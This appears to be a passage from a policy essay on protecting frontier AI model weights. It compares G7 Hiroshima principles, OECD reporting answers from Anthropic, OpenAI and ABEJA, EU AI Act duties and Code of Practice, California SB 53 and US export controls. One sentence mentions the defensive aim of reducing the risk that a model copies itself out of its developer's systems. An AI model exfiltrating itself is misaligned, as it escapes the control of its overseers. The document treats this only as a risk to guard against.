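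**A company guards only against its own loss.** Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that better security would cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. The improvement would be worth $100 million a year to the developer and $1.1 billion to society, including the developer. If it costs $300 million a year, the developer won't buy it, even though it would leave society $800 million a year better off.

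Real companies have somewhat broader concerns than this. They could lose government contracts and public trust after a theft, and some of their leaders care about the wider harm. But Anthropic cites a collective action problem to explain why it won't commit alone: if one careful developer stops to add protections while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, sees a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on security, and Faisal reports that she thinks the labs should be required to do more.

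Even if all three premises hold, not every developer should necessarily aim for SL5, because high security is expensive and slows research. RAND says that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A developer that accepts such limits alone could fall behind a less careful competitor, and a thief would then steal the competitor's weights instead.

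To reduce these burdens, companies can often have researchers use the weights through an interface that prevents copying, and can reserve the strictest rules for their most dangerous models. A rule that applies to every domestic developer would also keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. But it would not apply to foreign competitors, which is probably the strongest practical objection to requiring SL4 soon.

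High security can also concentrate power. At SL4, a company keeps details of its security system secret, vets its investors and puts preventing leaks ahead of other goals. Fewer people then know what its most powerful models can do, and an employee who sees something wrong may find it harder to warn the public. Reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community, which could give one government great influence over the company. Defenses against foreign spies would offer little protection from that government. RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect from an intelligence service that uses state power in its own country.

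A company can keep its weights secret while publishing its models' abilities and test results and letting independent reviewers inspect the rest in confidence. Controls that bind the chief executive, as Anthropic recommends, would also make it harder for a few people at the top to misuse a model. But these safeguards need separate rules, because a company could reach SL5 against outside attackers and still tell the public almost nothing.

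## How companies report on the principle and which later rules are binding

The G7 let each developer decide how much security is "robust", so outsiders depend on companies to explain their decisions. The main official channel for these explanations is a public questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization. The G7 had asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the Code of Conduct, and the questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

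### What the OECD asks about security

Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections. Item 2(g) covers most of principle six in five questions:

1. How does the organization assess cybersecurity risks and set policies to deal with them?
2. How does it protect its most valuable trade secrets, for example by limiting access to unreleased model weights, and how does it keep weights, algorithms, servers and datasets in a secure environment?
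3. How does it manage vulnerabilities?
4. How often does it review its security measures?
5. Does it have an insider threat detection program?

The questions follow action six of the Code closely and have the same gaps. The OECD does not ask which attackers a company expects to stop, how its defenses performed in tests, or whether anyone has stolen its weights.

Companies confirm that their answers are accurate, but the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. It also tells companies to leave out confidential information. This is sensible, because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help a thief, but it leaves out much of what readers need to judge those defenses. Participants can receive recognition under a Hiroshima Process brand, but the OECD says the brand does not certify that they comply with the Code.

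### What companies answered in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on 15 April 2025. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five security questions with one sentence that refers readers to two sections of the company's Transparency Hub. Anthropic lists the Hiroshima Code there among its related commitments. Linking to existing text saves work, but a company can edit its website at any time, so the report doesn't preserve what Anthropic claimed in April 2025. Readers also have to work out which passage answers which question.

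OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much more detailed. The company said it gives access to unreleased weights only to people "whose roles require it" and keeps the weights in secured infrastructure with encryption, real-time monitoring and physical security. A dedicated team works to prevent, detect and respond to insider threats. A committee of the board oversees the security program, and an independent auditor reviews the company's security measures at least once a year.

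Several of these phrases, including the rule about roles, come from the July 2023 White House commitments. The G7 had left that rule out of the Code. The yearly audit is the easiest claim to check, since it either took place or did not, but OpenAI did not name the auditor or summarize any findings. It also said its practices are "aligned with" standards such as ISO 27001, which is a weaker claim than being certified.

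ABEJA, a smaller Japanese developer, gave much shorter answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It described access controls that depend on the importance of the data, storage on secure cloud servers, and a security review at least once a year. On insider threats, ABEJA answered that its internal regulations prohibit them. This is effectively a "no" to the fifth question, because a prohibition does not detect threats. However, ABEJA has less to protect because it publishes its language model in a public repository.

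Neither OpenAI nor ABEJA specified which attackers its controls should stop. OpenAI's answer is therefore compatible with the security reviews reported in December 2026, which placed the company at or just below SL3. A company could truthfully give the same answer even if a determined criminal group could still steal from it.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examines the first 20 reports. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, says that companies combine several layers of protection. Common practices included penetration tests, real-time monitoring, encryption and zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's network. A few organizations were exploring security concerns related to artificial general intelligence. The OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems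 more robust and secure. This conclusion rests on the companies' own accounts, which nobody had verified.

Brookings found that the framework's flexibility makes companies' reports hard to compare and leaves the framework's purpose and audience unclear. Some participants wanted more structured questions but strongly objected to any ranking, which they thought would penalize honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to weak protections against insider threats would rank below one that doesn't disclose the same weakness. But if nobody compares the answers, companies gain little from having better defenses than their competitors.

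### Version 2.0 and the reports of October 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, and 57 organizations had pledged to take part by then, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The OECD wanted to make reporting easier, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and it invites participants to update their reports every year. Microsoft, one of the reporting companies, contributed to the informal task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

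The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the security topics but turns most of the questions into boxes to tick:

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and other valuable assets | Open question about access and storage | Boxes for need-to-know access, secure storage, protected hardware, access logs and confidentiality agreements |
| Insiders | Question about whether a detection program exists | Boxes for vetting, monitoring, training and response procedures |
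| Reviews | Question about how often they happen | Box for "regularly" reviewing security measures |
| AI agents | No separate question | Boxes for limits on what agents can do, human oversight, monitoring and logs |

Checkboxes make it easier to see which measures companies have in common, but they reveal less about how strong those measures are. A company that trains its staff but never monitors them can tick a box under insider risk, whereas version 1 included a direct question about a detection program. A company can also tick the box for trusted execution environments, the protected hardware used in confidential computing, without explaining which models run on it. Companies that rent their computers can answer that a provider handles security under contract. Companies still answer one open-ended question, in which they describe their main security measures and identify those that protect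 especially sensitive assets.

The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. The October group included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and, for the first time, Cohere. It also included an American organization, probably Google, whose name is missing from the OECD's list. The main change for the returning companies is the form, which now has the same boxes for all of them. This should make their answers easier to compare than the earlier essay from OpenAI and link from Anthropic. But a company may leave most of the security boxes blank and describe its overall approach under "Other".

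Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia have never reported, although Meta and Mistral helped shape the framework. The list has no reports from Chinese companies either. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not updated its answers by 19 November 2026. Because the system is voluntary, it can't do much to make companies report or update their answers, and outsiders may know least about security at the companies that don't report.

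### The European Union's rules

Hersey (2025) noticed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies' first reports emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty also applies to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, and it covers models whose weights are published.

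This duty is legally binding, although "adequate" is no more precise than "robust". It took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market get two extra years. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duty and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not cite the Hiroshima texts, but its drafters almost certainly used them. Recital 115, which explains the duty, suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through "operational security measures for information security". Principle six lists the same four examples in the same order, followed by the same phrase about operational security. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, weeks after the G7 published the principles, and the European Commission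 had taken part in the Hiroshima Process. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, so Recital 115 does not make these measures mandatory.

The recital is clearer than principle six about what can go wrong. It mentions accidental leaks, unauthorized releases, attempts to get around safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorized access and model theft.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes in more detail what "adequate" means. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still applies to any of its models that pose systemic risk. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

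In that chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories promise to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defenses should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Principle six has no equivalent. The Code does not list foreign states separately, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. Leading developers would struggle to argue that they don't expect such attacks.

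The Code of Practice also lists specific measures. Signatories should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and vet people who could gain access to them. They should also check training data for signs of tampering and reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of their systems, two dangers that action six of the Hiroshima Code does not mention. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

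Companies do not have to apply these protections to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. As open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover more models, and a company could no longer be required to protect a model it has not changed. This might be reasonable for theft, but it is harder to justify for tampering, because customers who rely on an older model still need it intact.

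Signatories also have to write a document explaining how they manage these risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is a sample of such a document and includes a section on security mitigations.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

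In one respect, this wording goes further than principle six. "Modification" covers tampering with weights, though not with training data. "Internal" parties include employees, and the law makes no exception for sophisticated insiders. But the state sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by publishing modest plans and following them.

California's law makes a company's own description of its security enforceable, which the OECD's questionnaire does not. The OECD could do nothing if OpenAI stopped its yearly audits, but if the company had promised those audits in its California framework, the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a leading developer, and the company may redact details from the published framework to protect its trade secrets or its security.

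The rules on reporting theft are weaker. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access to weights, or their theft or modification, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a company's best model and nobody got hurt, the company would have nothing to report under this part of the definition. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

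In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation to close this gap. It would count any theft of a covered model's weights, or any deliberate and malicious change to them, as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 does not cite the Hiroshima texts either. It requires companies to explain how they incorporate "international standards" but does not name the G7. SB 53 uses the phrase "unreleased model weights", but so do the American commitments of 2023, so the shared wording is weak evidence that California borrowed from the G7.

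| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of models with systemic risk | Companies that sign | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Attackers or acts named | None in the article; leaks, theft and others in the recital | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders |
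| Who enforces | European Commission | European Commission, through the Act | State attorney general |
| Since when | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Published July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Link to Hiroshima | Near-identical wording, no citation | No citation in the security commitment | No citation |

Companies seem to be preparing for the EU and California rules together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both "systemic risk", the EU's term, and "critical safety incidents", California's term, and has a separate chapter on security.

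### Export controls and the White House Accord

The EU and California require companies to protect their weights from unauthorized access. Export controls restrict what a company may choose to send abroad and to whom. A developer with perfect security could still break export law by sending its weights to a foreign partner, and following export law would not protect the weights from hackers.

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters could send weights to certain allied countries under an exception. The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar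 exemption.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The control on weights therefore never took practical effect. Even if it had, it would have worked mainly on companies that ask permission and done little to stop thieves.

In June 2026 the department used export controls differently. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on 12 June the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The order determined whether Anthropic could offer the models but did not set requirements for protecting them. Withdrawing a model can stop customers from misusing or distilling it, but the weights remain on the company's servers, where someone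 could still try to steal them.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, may do more for security inside companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover model weights, auditors could examine how companies protect them, even at Meta and Nvidia, which have never answered the OECD's questions.
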